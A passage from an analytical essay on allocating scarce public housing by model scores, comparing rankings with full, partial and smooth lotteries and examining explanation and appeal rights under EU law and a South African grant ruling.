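A weighted lottery is easier to defend in theory than to use for allocating a city's flats. Ranking households requires only the order of their claims, but weighting their chances requires the ratios between claims, which many scores can't provide. If two households score 20 and 10, weighting by score gives the first a two-thirds chance. Adding ten points to both scores keeps the order the same but cuts that chance to three-fifths. If the questionnaire's zero point is arbitrary, there is no reason to prefer either figure. An equal draw among households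 with close claims avoids this problem because officials only have to judge that the claims are close.

### What a lost chance is worth

Once a draw is over, the 60 households that lost have neither a flat nor a chance of one. The philosopher Tim Henning and the political theorist Peter Stone both deny that a chance can stand in for the good itself. Piller agrees that a lottery doesn't divide a good. After two people split a cake, there is nothing left to allocate, but after two people are given equal chances of a flat, the whole flat must still go to one of them. However, Piller thinks Broome's argument survives, because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whatever a chance is worth to someone who loses.

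That version is easier to defend, but a supporter of ranking can say that applying one formula to everyone also treats people equally. Broome would answer that the ranking gives no weight to household 21's claim, even though it is almost as strong as household 20's. Someone who thinks the stronger claim should win will not see that as unfair, and Piller concedes that the case for a draw between nearly equal claims persuades only people who share the intuition behind it.

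### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone defends lotteries on other grounds in *The Luck of the Draw* (Stone, 2011). He argues that a draw has a "sanitizing effect" because it uses no reasons, so bad reasons can't influence it. It keeps out good reasons too, so he recommends it only where the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. This fits his earlier view, in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone, 2009), that fair treatment depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good, not on who receives it.

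In the earlier example, 12 households had the same score and six places were left. The score gives no reason to choose between them, but a caseworker who had to choose might favour the politest applicants, or those who phoned most often. A draw prevents that and also removes some incentives to manipulate the result. Elster notes that even if fitness were the only thing that mattered and was easy to measure, an army might draft soldiers by lot so that men would have less reason to injure themselves. *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone, 2010) treats this as another case of the sanitizing effect.

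The argument for drawing lots is strongest when claims are tied. When claims differ, Stone thinks the stronger one should win, so his argument doesn't support Broome's weighted odds. But a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in claims. Jain and colleagues point to a census dataset, often used to test income predictions, in which 95 per cent of people have recorded characteristics that match examples in both the high-income and low-income groups. A model can still score these people differently from others, but it can't determine from those records which of them belong in which group.

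Bad reasons can also get into the formula, as happened with Wisconsin's racially skewed scores. Drawing lots among pupils with a wide range of scores would have reduced the effect of that skew, though it would have discarded some accurate information.

### When the same people lose every time

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are less troubled by arbitrary decisions than by repeated ones. They think an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not ordinarily wrong the people it turns away, because they can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses the same system, it may reject the same people everywhere they apply. Jain and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same hiring-software vendor. Systems from different vendors can also reject the same people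 if the systems were trained on the same data.

Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification even when the system is accurate, and that an arbitrary system lacks one. They propose making the decisions less uniform. Several models are often about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. If an employer picks one of those models at random for each decision, a good candidate whom one model always rejects will sometimes get through, with little or no loss of accuracy.

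The argument applies less directly to housing. A household needs only one flat, so if several agencies share a ranking, the first houses the top 20 households and the second houses the next 20. The problem arises over time, as new applicants with higher scores keep arriving and the same households stay below the cut-off. Drawing lots in each round would house the same number of people but spread the refusals more evenly. If each draw gave a household a one-in-four chance, it would have about a 24 per cent chance of losing five times in a row.

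Whether that is an improvement depends on who keeps losing. Household C might lose every time under a ranking by benefit, but will probably find a stable home anyway. Household A would keep losing under a ranking by likely success, and almost certainly won't find a stable home without help, so spreading the refusals matters more in that case. Early refusals can also make later ones more likely. Jain and colleagues note that hospitals often allocate treatment by life expectancy, which depends partly on the care people had in the past.

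### Why people resist lotteries

These arguments about whether a lottery is fair don't show that applicants will see it as fair. Elster favoured lotteries in some cases because using them honestly acknowledges the limits of what anyone can know. He asked why people so rarely use them, and answered that people want reasons to determine the outcome and keep looking for reasons after the useful ones have run out. In custody disputes, he argued, courts often can't establish which parent would be better for the child, and the long search for an answer can harm the child more than a coin toss would.

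Elster also cited an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Some people had a choice between two good flats, one cheaper and the other closer to campus. Others had a choice between two worse flats, one of which was both cheaper and closer. More people in the first group put off choosing so they could keep looking, even though they risked losing two good flats. Apparently they cared more about having a clear reason for their choice than about getting a good flat.

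A lottery doesn't give losers a reason why they lost. Elster thought that equal chances might seem acceptable before the result was known, but that the loser might then complain of never having had a fair hearing. He cited a study of the American draft lottery in which men with unlucky numbers tended to lose self-esteem.

Elster was especially doubtful about using lotteries to console people. In his example, a teacher marks every paper correctly, then gives a B to one in ten of the A papers, chosen at random, so that a B is less of a blow to everyone who gets one. Once the students know that correct marks exist, some of those with a B will insist on getting their correct mark. Elster thought a lottery can spare people's feelings as a side effect if there is another good reason to hold it, such as the cost of more careful assessment. But a city that has already scored all 80 households, and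 believes the scores, would find it hard to tell the fourth household that it lost its flat in a draw held to make the other refusals easier to accept.

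## How partial lotteries work and what they cost in accuracy

A partial lottery gives places outright to the clearly strongest applicants, rejects the clearly weakest and draws lots only among those in between, so the fourth household would get its flat. Most working designs come from research funding, where agencies have awarded some grants by lot since 2013. The designs differ in how they pick out the middle group and in whether everyone in it has the same chance.

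What a lottery costs depends on how quickly the expected benefit falls as one goes down the ranking. Suppose the household ranked first has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting from a flat, meaning that it would have a stable home with the flat but not without it, and that this chance falls by half a percentage point with each rank. The household ranked r then benefits with probability

0.80 − 0.005(r − 1)

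so household 20 has a 70.5 per cent chance of benefiting, household 21 has 70 per cent and household 80 has 40.5 per cent. These invented figures are more generous than the earlier ones, and for now they are exactly right. If the city gives its 20 flats to the top 20 households, it can expect 20 × 0.80 − 0.005 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 15.05 successes.

### Drawing among everyone who qualifies

The simplest partial lottery rejects everyone below a minimum standard and gives everyone else an equal chance. The British Academy awards its Small Research Grants this way. Its fellows judge which applications are good enough, and it then picks among those at random. If the city set the minimum at rank 40, half of the top 40 households would get flats and the expected number of successes would fall to 14.05. With no minimum, it would fall to 12.05.

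A lottery that gives everyone above a cutoff the same chance can house the household ranked 40th and turn away the one ranked first. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, think applicants would find that unacceptable. They propose a condition called ex post validity, under which a clearly weaker applicant never wins while a clearly stronger one loses.

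A weighted lottery makes such results less likely but doesn't exclude them. In the version that Jain and colleagues propose, the city draws one household at a time, with odds in proportion to claims, then removes the winner and repeats the draw until the flats run out. If the strength of a claim is measured by the chance of benefiting, household 1 has about a 32 per cent chance of getting a flat and household 80 about 18 per cent. The expected number of successes is about 12.4, barely more than in an even draw, because the strongest claim is only twice as strong as the weakest. Broome's theory of fairness may recommend odds in proportion to claims, but here they lose most of the extra successes that the ranking gained.

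### Drawing only near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. It gives k − k′ of the places to the applicants with the strongest claims and holds a weighted draw for the other k′ among the n′ applicants closest to the cut-off. In their main setting, the draw covers half the places, and the number of people in it equals the total number of places. For the city, this means the top ten applicants are guaranteed flats and those ranked 11 to 30 enter a draw for the other ten.

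The top ten households yield 7.775 expected successes. The 20 households in the draw have a 70.25 per cent chance of benefiting on average, so if each is equally likely to be drawn, the ten flats yield 7.025. The total is 14.80, a loss of 0.25 expected successes. Weighting the draw by claims would recover only about 0.01, because the claims are so close together.

The loss is small because the draw only swaps households with similar prospects. If the city draws for m places among the m households on each side of the cut-off, and the chance of benefiting falls by d with each rank, the expected loss is dm²/2 successes. Doubling the size of the draw therefore quadruples the loss. A draw for all 20 flats among the top 40 households loses one success on average, while a draw for five flats among ranks 16 to 25 loses about a sixteenth of one.

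| Rule for the 20 flats | Expected successes | Loss | Rise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking | 15.05 | – | – |
| Ten certain, even draw for ten among ranks 11 to 30 | 14.80 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Even draw among the top 40 | 14.05 | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Weighted draw among all 80 | about 12.4 | 17% | 21% |
| Even draw among all 80 | 12.05 | 20% | 25% |

### What would repay the loss

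The last column shows the factor by which greater trust in a lottery would have to multiply its expected successes to match the ranking's. This break-even factor is the ranking's expected successes divided by the lottery's, which is 15.05/14.80, or about 1.017, for the partial lottery and 15.05/12.05, or about 1.249, for the draw among all 80.

Higher take-up could make up for the lost accuracy. If 80 per cent of the households offered a flat under the ranking move in and stay, that share would have to rise to 81.4 per cent under the partial lottery. Under the full draw it would have to reach 99.9 per cent, so in a city where take-up is already higher than 80 per cent, no improvement in take-up would be enough. A rise in take-up helps only if refused flats would otherwise stand empty or tenancies would otherwise fail. If the city can offer a refused flat to the next household on the list,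 the refusal does very little harm.

The factor could also come from how long the programme survives politically, which depends on the 60 households without a flat as well as the 20 with one. If public anger would end the programme after ten years under the ranking, the programme would have to last ten years and two months under the partial lottery, or twelve and a half years under the full draw, to do as much good.

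Two months is a small gain to require, but no city could check whether it had gained them, or detect a difference of a quarter of a success per round. An official who adopts a partial lottery to win acceptance gives up little accuracy, though nobody will ever know whether the choice helped. A full lottery gives up much more, so adopting one requires evidence of a large effect.

### How much the scores say near the line

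These losses assume that the predictions are right. If the real differences between households are only half as large as the predicted ones, each lottery loses half as many successes. Research funding offers some evidence on this, since funders use reviewers' scores to rank applications much as the city uses predictions to rank households.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) uses later citations to compare ways of filling extra places from 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), rejected between 2017 and 2024. Picking the papers with the highest average reviewer scores beat a lottery at all four numbers of extra places tested. It also beat a rule that favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. When the extra places equalled a tenth of the year's accepted papers, the average-score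 picks ranked 7.75 percentile points higher on citations than the picks made by the enthusiastic-reviewer rule, which did about as well as a lottery.

So reviewers' scores were informative even among rejected papers, and ignoring them reduced accuracy. However, the lottery in that comparison drew from all the rejected papers, including the hopeless ones, so it resembles the city's draw among all 80 households more than its draw among ranks 11 to 30.

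Scores close to the cut-off are much less reliable. Wang cites an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues (2011), who resampled reviewers' scores to see what different reviewers might have decided. Of 620 grants that won funding, 59 per cent would have missed out in some of the resamples. This supports drawing lots for places near the cut-off, but it gives no reason to put the top household in the draw.

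### The Swiss method for finding the middle group

The choice of ranks 11 to 30 was arbitrary. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, instead uses the uncertainty in its scores to determine how many applicants enter the draw. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the method.

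The method starts with a statistical model in which each score is the sum of the overall average, the proposal's true quality, the reviewer's strictness or generosity, and random error. Fitting the model to a panel's scores gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal. The method uses these ranges to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is better. For example, if a proposal has two competitors, one with a 30 per cent chance of being better and the other with a 10 per cent chance, its expected rank is 1.4.

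The SNSF then draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal has an interval that contains its true rank with 50 per cent probability. The SNSF funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose interval straddles the line enter a lottery with equal odds for the remaining money.

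Heyard and colleagues tried this method on the proposals that five fellowship panels had discussed in February 2020. Three panels didn't need a draw because the gap at the funding line was clear enough. The science and engineering panel had 18 proposals and six fellowships. The method funded four proposals, rejected ten, and put the other four into a draw for the remaining two fellowships.

The size of the draw depends heavily on the width of the intervals. Statisticians more often report 95 per cent intervals, which would have put more proposals into the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the use of 50 per cent intervals a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. The method measures uncertainty carefully, but people still have to decide how much uncertainty justifies a draw.

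The SNSF draws lots sparingly. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the first draw for its project grants in mathematics, natural science and engineering, in March 2021, involved 9 of 278 proposals. Staff write each proposal's number on paper, seal it in an opaque capsule and draw the capsules from a clear bowl while being filmed. Letters to applicants mention the draw, so those who lose it learn that they came close to being funded.

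### Drawing lots among machine predictions

A city that ranks households with one model has no panel of reviewers whose disagreements it can measure. Jain and colleagues suggest approximating one by training 11 models, each on a random half of the records. Households that every model places in the top 20 get a flat. Those that only some models place there enter a draw for the remaining flats, with odds proportional to the number of models that placed them there. A household enters the draw because its prediction is unstable, which isn't quite the same as being close to the cut-off.

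They tested this method, and the simpler draw near the cut-off, on records of 78,294 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. None had received help, so the records show how long each person stayed out of work without it. About 44 per cent were still unemployed a year later. The aim was to pick the quarter of people most likely to remain unemployed that long, and the researchers scored each rule by the share of its picks who did.

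Following the ranking gave a share of about 63 per cent. The partial lottery with half the places in the draw, the same proportions as in the city's example, gave about 0.8 percentage points less. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the 11-model method put 32 per cent of the places into a draw and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a draw of the same size near the cut-off.

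Most of the variants tested lost less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions were mainly single decision trees, which lost between 1.2 and 4.9 points when the 11-model method set the size of the draw. Trees trained on different halves of the data disagreed so much that in one case 97 per cent of the places went into the draw. Losses that large are due at least as much to the instability of the model as to the lottery.

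This was a replay of old records, so it did not affect who got a place. It measured how well each rule found people at high risk, but not how much they would have benefited from help. If people with higher risk scores gained no more from help than others, as seemed to be the case in Kentucky, drawing lots may not have reduced the overall benefit.

### Fewer people rejected everywhere

A lottery loses some accuracy but can reduce systemic exclusion, the repeated rejection that worries Creel and Hellman. Jain and colleagues measure it with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they share one ranking, they all reject the same 75 per cent. If each instead runs its own lottery with equal chances for everyone, the rate falls to 0.75³, or about 42 per cent.

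Simulations with 1,000 invented people give more realistic figures than those two extremes. Each decision-maker in them sees a slightly different estimate of the strength of everyone's claim. With places for a quarter of the people, claims that followed a bell curve and more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2 per cent of expected benefit cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20 per cent. The size of the cut depends on how closely the decision-makers agree to begin with. If they already pick very different people, few people are rejected by all of them, so a lottery makes little difference.

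### Why uncertainty alone doesn't justify a draw

Goldberg and colleagues show that uncertainty about who is best isn't enough to justify a lottery, though people often defend lotteries that way. If a funder has a complete probability model, one that assigns a probability to every combination of true quality and review scores, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as any lottery.

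A lottery can't have a better expected result than the best fixed choice, because its expected result is an average over the fixed choices it might select. The city's draw among ranks 11 to 30 selects one of 184,756 possible groups of ten households. Together with the ten certain flats, these groups average 14.80 expected successes, and the best of them, ranks 11 to 20, gives 15.05. Doubts about the scores don't change this, because a complete model already includes them in each household's probability. If two households are still exactly tied, a draw between them doesn't change the expected result.

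The SNSF's method relies on a complete model to calculate expected ranks. Under that model, funding the best set of proposals outright would do at least as well as holding a draw, so the draw needs another justification.

The proposition leaves out fairness, because it values a rule only by who ends up with the places, whereas Broome's argument is about the chances people had beforehand. It also leaves out acceptance, which matters if people respond to how the city chose as well as to whom it chose. Finally, it leaves out learning. A draw creates two similar groups, one with help and one without. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's grant lottery in this way to compare the output, over an average of 3.8 years, of 88 researchers who had or hadn't won funding. What a city learns from a draw is useful in later rounds,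 so a calculation about this year's flats omits that value.

### Protecting against the worst case

The remaining justification is that the decision-maker lacks a complete model. Goldberg and colleagues assume that a funder knows only an interval in which each proposal's quality lies, such as the range from its lowest to its highest score. If one proposal's interval lies wholly above another's, that proposal is better. If the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better, and the funder doesn't assign a probability to each possibility.

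Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximise the expected number of truly top-k proposals selected under the least favourable ranking that the intervals allow. A second step shifts chances from weaker to stronger proposals wherever one clearly beats the other, so that the result satisfies ex post validity. The last step is the draw. On a laptop, the whole procedure took less than five minutes for more than 11,000 conference papers.

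Suppose the city knows which ten households are strongest and which 50 are weakest, but nothing about the order of the 20 in between. Ten of those 20 belong in the true top 20. If the city picks ranks 11 to 20, in the worst case it misses all ten and gets only half of the true top 20. An even draw among the 20 finds five of the ten on average, whatever the true order, for an expected total of 15. MERIT would therefore choose the even draw.

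That is the same partial lottery that lost 1.7 per cent when the predictions were right, so a cautious official might accept that small loss as protection against the worst case. But the worst case requires everyone ranked 21 to 30 to be better than everyone ranked 11 to 20, which is very unlikely if the score has any predictive value. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a decision-maker with a trustworthy probability model may prefer a fixed choice. In their simulations, MERIT did about as well on average as the Swiss method and the model's own ranking. In the worst case, it found up to 19 percentage points more of the true top group than the Swiss method, as expected of a method designed for that case.

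Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, adding a place can reduce an applicant's chance of getting one, which an official would have trouble explaining to applicants. Suppose household 1 is clearly better than households 3 and 4, while household 2's interval overlaps with everyone's. With one flat, either household 1 or household 2 could be the best, so each has a one-in-two chance. With two flats, household 1 is certain to be in the top two, so it gets one. Any of the other three could also be in the top two, so they draw for the remaining flat and household 2's chance drops to one in three. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss method to real grant data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent.

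### When one point changes everything

A draw with equal chances still has a sharp cut-off, but it now falls between those in the draw and those left out. In the city's partial lottery, household 30 has a one-in-two chance and household 31 has none, though a slight rise in household 31's score would make them swap places.

In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) searched each of several sets of real reviews for the one-point change to a single score that most changed the applicants' chances. They used papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and imagined a competition in which a tenth of the accepted papers would win a slot for a talk. One changed point could shift a paper's chance by more than 0.3 under MERIT and by more than 0.5 under the Swiss method. With reviews of Swiss grant proposals, the largest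 shifts were 0.47 under MERIT and 0.92 under the Swiss method.

These are the worst changes a deliberate search could find, and most one-point changes would do far less. The researchers also used simpler intervals than the SNSF does, based on leaving out one reviewer at a time. An ordinary cut-off is no better, since a single point can move an applicant's chance from 0 to 1. But a lottery is meant to make small differences in scores matter less, and a shift of 0.92 defeats that purpose.

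### A draw without sharp edges

As a remedy, Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which an applicant's chance rises steadily with the score. The method multiplies each score by a chosen slope, adds the same intercept to each result, and then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. The intercept is the number that makes the chances add up to the number of places.

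Suppose four candidates with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 are competing for two places. Multiplying the scores by a slope of 2 gives 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.6. Adding an intercept of −0.6 then gives their chances of winning a place, which are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 and add up to the two places available. The expected total score of the winners is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.44, compared with 1.5 for taking the top two.

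The draw needs only one random number. The candidates' chances lie end to end along a line two units long, with the second candidate covering 0 to 0.2, the third 0.2 to 1, and the fourth 1 to 2. One winner is the candidate at a random point between 0 and 1, and the other is the candidate exactly one unit further on. The fourth candidate therefore always wins, joined by the second if the random point falls below 0.2 and by the third otherwise.

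Suppose a reviewer raises the second candidate's score from 0.4 to 0.5. The intercept falls to about −0.67, the second candidate's chance rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and the third and fourth candidates each lose about seven percentage points. Nobody's chance jumps, because when one score changes by x, the sizes of the changes in everyone's chances add up to at most 2 × slope × x. Adding a place also never lowers anyone's chance.

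For the city, a slope of 10 guarantees the top ten households a flat and gives those below rank 30 no chance, as in the even draw. Between those ranks, the chance falls by five percentage points per rank, from 97.5 per cent for household 11 to 2.5 per cent for household 30. The expected number of successes is 14.97, a loss of 0.08, which is a third of the loss from the even draw among the same households. A rise of 0.6 per cent in take-up or survival would make up for it.

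The loss can be larger when the scores are less regular than in this example, but Goldberg and colleagues prove that it never exceeds k(1 − k/n)/(4 × slope). With 20 places, 80 households and a slope of 10, the limit is 0.375. They also prove that no equally smooth rule can guarantee a loss below about three-quarters of that limit.

Unlike a weighted lottery, the method gives the same chances if the city adds ten points to every score, because the intercept falls to compensate. It still requires the size of the gaps between scores to be meaningful. If a city trusts only the order of its scores, or only that some households are clearly ahead of others, Goldberg and colleagues recommend a method based on intervals, such as MERIT.

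Somebody also has to choose the slope and defend it. A steep slope comes close to following the ranking, and a shallow one comes close to an even draw among all 80 households. With a slope of 10, the city would have to tell household 30 that its chance of a flat was one in forty, and household 31 that it had none.

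## The case for explanation and a right to challenge

A lottery limits the harm a wrong score can do near the cut-off, but it doesn't correct the score. Suppose a mother has twice stayed in a women's refuge, which recorded her under a different surname. The city's model therefore counts no shelter stays, predicts a low risk and ranks her 45th, too low to enter a lottery among ranks 11 to 30. City staff have no reason to reopen her file, but she would quickly spot the mistake if she could read it.

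The best argument for giving reasons and hearing appeals is that, unlike a lottery, they may increase acceptance without reducing accuracy. An appeal that corrects the mother's record makes the ranking more accurate and may also make her more willing to accept the result. Applicants know things that no database contains, as the St. Louis caseworkers evidently did, and have a strong motive to mention them.

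When the city ranks a family low, it judges the family's income, its illnesses and what will probably happen to it next year. People could reasonably expect to hear and answer such a judgement even if appeals rarely changed anything. The city owes less of an explanation to families who lose a draw, because a draw involves no judgement about them.

### What a right to challenge consists of

Lyons, Velloso and Miller, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), analysed 65 submissions on Australia's AI Ethics Framework and found no consensus on what contestability means, but the contributors agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. They also thought that challenging an algorithm's decision should involve the same processes as challenging a person's, and that someone has to decide what people can contest and make the process accessible.

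The mother first needs to be told that a model ranked her, that she can object, and by when. She also needs the reasons for her ranking and access to the data behind them. If her letter mentions only "limited history of shelter use", she may think the city considered her two stays and judged them limited. She will know the file is wrong if she can see that it records zero stays.

Correcting an error means changing the record and running the score again. The correction also has to reach the refuge's own records, or the error may return the next time the city imports them. The record has no field for some facts, such as a violent former partner having found her new address. For those, she needs a human reviewer with the time to listen and the power to depart from the score.

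The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that the right to human intervention in European law should shape the design of a system as well as what happens after a decision. In the city's case, that would mean recording where each figure came from and keeping old versions of the model. Otherwise a reviewer can't reconstruct why the mother came 45th.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), distinguish rights of challenge that set precise rules from those that set a general standard. "A fair opportunity to object" is a standard, while "21 days to object and a written answer within 14" is a rule. Rules suit people without lawyers, who can check a deadline more easily than they can argue about fairness. Kaminski and Urban also ask whether the law guarantees only a procedure or gives the challenger substantive rights as well. The difference matters for housing,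 because a reviewer with no test to apply can hear every objection and change nothing. To create a substantive right, the city could promise a flat to any household whose corrected score would have put it above the cut-off.

### When the places are already gone

Keeping that promise means another household goes without a flat. The city has only 20 flats, whereas a tax office can correct a wrongly refused refund without taking one from another taxpayer. The city can hardly evict a family that has just moved in, but it can hold some flats back for appeals, or give successful appellants the next vacant flats, which displaces somebody in a later round.

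Suppose the city offers 18 flats at once and reserves two more for six weeks while it hears appeals. If no appeal succeeds, the reserved flats go to households 19 and 20. Of the 60 households ranked below them, six would have ranked in the top 18 if their files had no errors. Three of the six appeal, and two succeed. A third of the other 54 also appeal, and the reviewer mistakenly allows one of these 18 unfounded appeals. Three households have then won appeals, so the city draws lots among them for the two reserved flats.

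Suppose a flat has a 78 per cent chance of benefiting a household whose file was corrected, a 70 per cent chance for each of households 19 and 20, and a 55 per cent chance for a household that won its appeal by mistake. Without appeals, the two flats would have produced 1.40 expected successes. The table shows how the result depends on the reviewer's mistakes.

| Unfounded appeals allowed, out of 18 | Chance that a reserved flat goes to a wrongly ranked household | Expected successes from the two flats | Change |
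|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.56 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.41 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.33 | −0.07 |

A sound appeal improves on household 20 by eight percentage points, while a mistaken one does 15 points worse. On these figures, appeals raise the expected benefit only if at least about two-thirds of the successful ones are sound. The gain would be larger if the errors hid bigger differences, such as the one between households B and C.

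Even a perfect reviewer would correct only some of the errors, because three of the six wrongly ranked households never appealed. No one appeals against getting a flat either, so households with errors in their favour keep their places. When an appeal succeeds, household 20 loses its flat instead, though its own file may be accurate and it has no say in the appeal. In a lawsuit, the person who stood to lose would normally get a hearing too.

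The reserve also leaves two flats empty for six weeks, or about 1 per cent of the time the 20 flats could be occupied in a year. A city can avoid much of this vacancy by sending every household its record before running the model. The mother would then correct the record of her shelter stays before anyone received an offer, and the city could keep the reserve for cases that need a reviewer's judgement.

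Appeals can also reveal faults that affect people who never appealed. If the mother's case shows that the refuge's records don't match the city's, officials can check the records of all 80 households. That could improve accuracy more than the two reserved flats do. The possibility of such widespread faults is also a reason not to treat an algorithm's decision exactly like a person's, since a faulty data link affects everyone whose records pass through it, while a caseworker's mistake may affect only one family.

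### What different explanations let people contest

A refusal letter can explain a ranking in several ways, and each gives the mother grounds for a different kind of challenge.

| Kind of explanation | What the letter might contain | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | No recorded shelter stays; relatives living nearby | Whether those facts are right, and whether they should count |
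| What would have changed the result | Two recorded shelter stays would have led to an offer | Whether an error made the difference |
| Position and cut-off | Ranked 45th of 80; first offers stopped at 18th | Whether officials applied the cut-off correctly |

She can use a list of main factors to see where to look for mistakes, but not to find out whether correcting them would get her a flat. The list also depends partly on how the city compiles it, because when factors overlap, as low income and rent arrears do, there is more than one defensible way to calculate how much each contributed to a score.

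An explanation of what would have changed the result answers the question she probably cares about most. But many different changes could have moved her above the cut-off, and the city chooses which to report. If it tells her that she would have got a flat if she had no relatives nearby, she has nothing to correct. In a ranking, the explanation also holds only if everyone else's score stays the same. If ten households have refuge stays missing from their files, the city could truthfully tell each of them that two more stays would have led to an offer, but correcting all ten files would not get all ten a flat.

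Her position and the cut-off help her decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. A household ranked 21st may need only a small correction, while one ranked 75th probably needs a large one. The figures also show that the city refused most people because it had only 20 flats, which the other explanations can obscure. But they don't show what the city believes about her.

None of these explanations is much use to someone who objects to the target. If household C thinks the city should rank by likely success instead of risk, it needs to know the city's rule and have somewhere to challenge it. A reviewer who accepted C's argument would have to rank all 80 households again, so the city council or a court should hear that argument instead.

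### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public housing queue would more likely rely on a law, which must then contain its own suitable safeguards.

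In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a city to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every refusal. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned credit, but an official who works down a ranked list also seems to draw strongly on the scores.

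Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. In February 2025 the court explained this requirement in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not sufficient. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

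Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system. Whoever used the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Article 86 doesn't give anyone a right to have the decision changed.

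It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the uses in Annex III as high-risk. So Article 86 formally applies already, but probably has little practical effect before that date. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and most were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

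A public body such as a city has until 2 August 2030 to comply if it puts its ranking system into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design. For now, a household in the EU that is refused help has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

A South African court has considered what happens when people can't correct an automated decision. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. It has about eight million recipients, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets applicants by checking government databases and their bank accounts, but it doesn't rank them.

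The judgment in Twala (2025), *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, describes how the checks went wrong. The bank check treated applicants as having too much income if more than R624 entered their account in a month, even if the money was a one-off payment or belonged to a relative who shared the account. The databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, often listed people who were no longer active on them. The two organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 report estimating that out-of-date employment data could lead SASSA to reject 35 per cent of eligible people.

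Applicants could appeal within 90 days, but only online and only on the evidence they had originally submitted. Someone whose bank deposit was really a loan could not send in proof of it. The state conceded in court that this process was too narrow, but argued that a wider one would correct mistaken exclusions, so the checks could stay. Judge Leonard Twala disagreed, partly because people who needed food would have to wait too long for an appeal.

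In January 2025 he ruled that the database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence and the online-only application process were unconstitutional. He found that the rules kept out eligible people to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules took effect in April 2022. The checks can't explain all of that fall, because the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time.

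The government appealed, warning that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Damons reports that it had not ruled by 25 November.

The ruling doesn't forbid automation. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The case applies only partly to the city's flats, because the grant is meant for everyone who qualifies. A successful appeal costs the state R370 a month and doesn't take another person's grant. But the judge also refused to accept the budget as fixed, and held that a government that knows how many people qualify should plan to pay them. Two organisations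 with lawyers raised that point, which individual appellants could not have done through an online form that didn't accept bank statements.

### Who appeals, who games the system and who is merely placated

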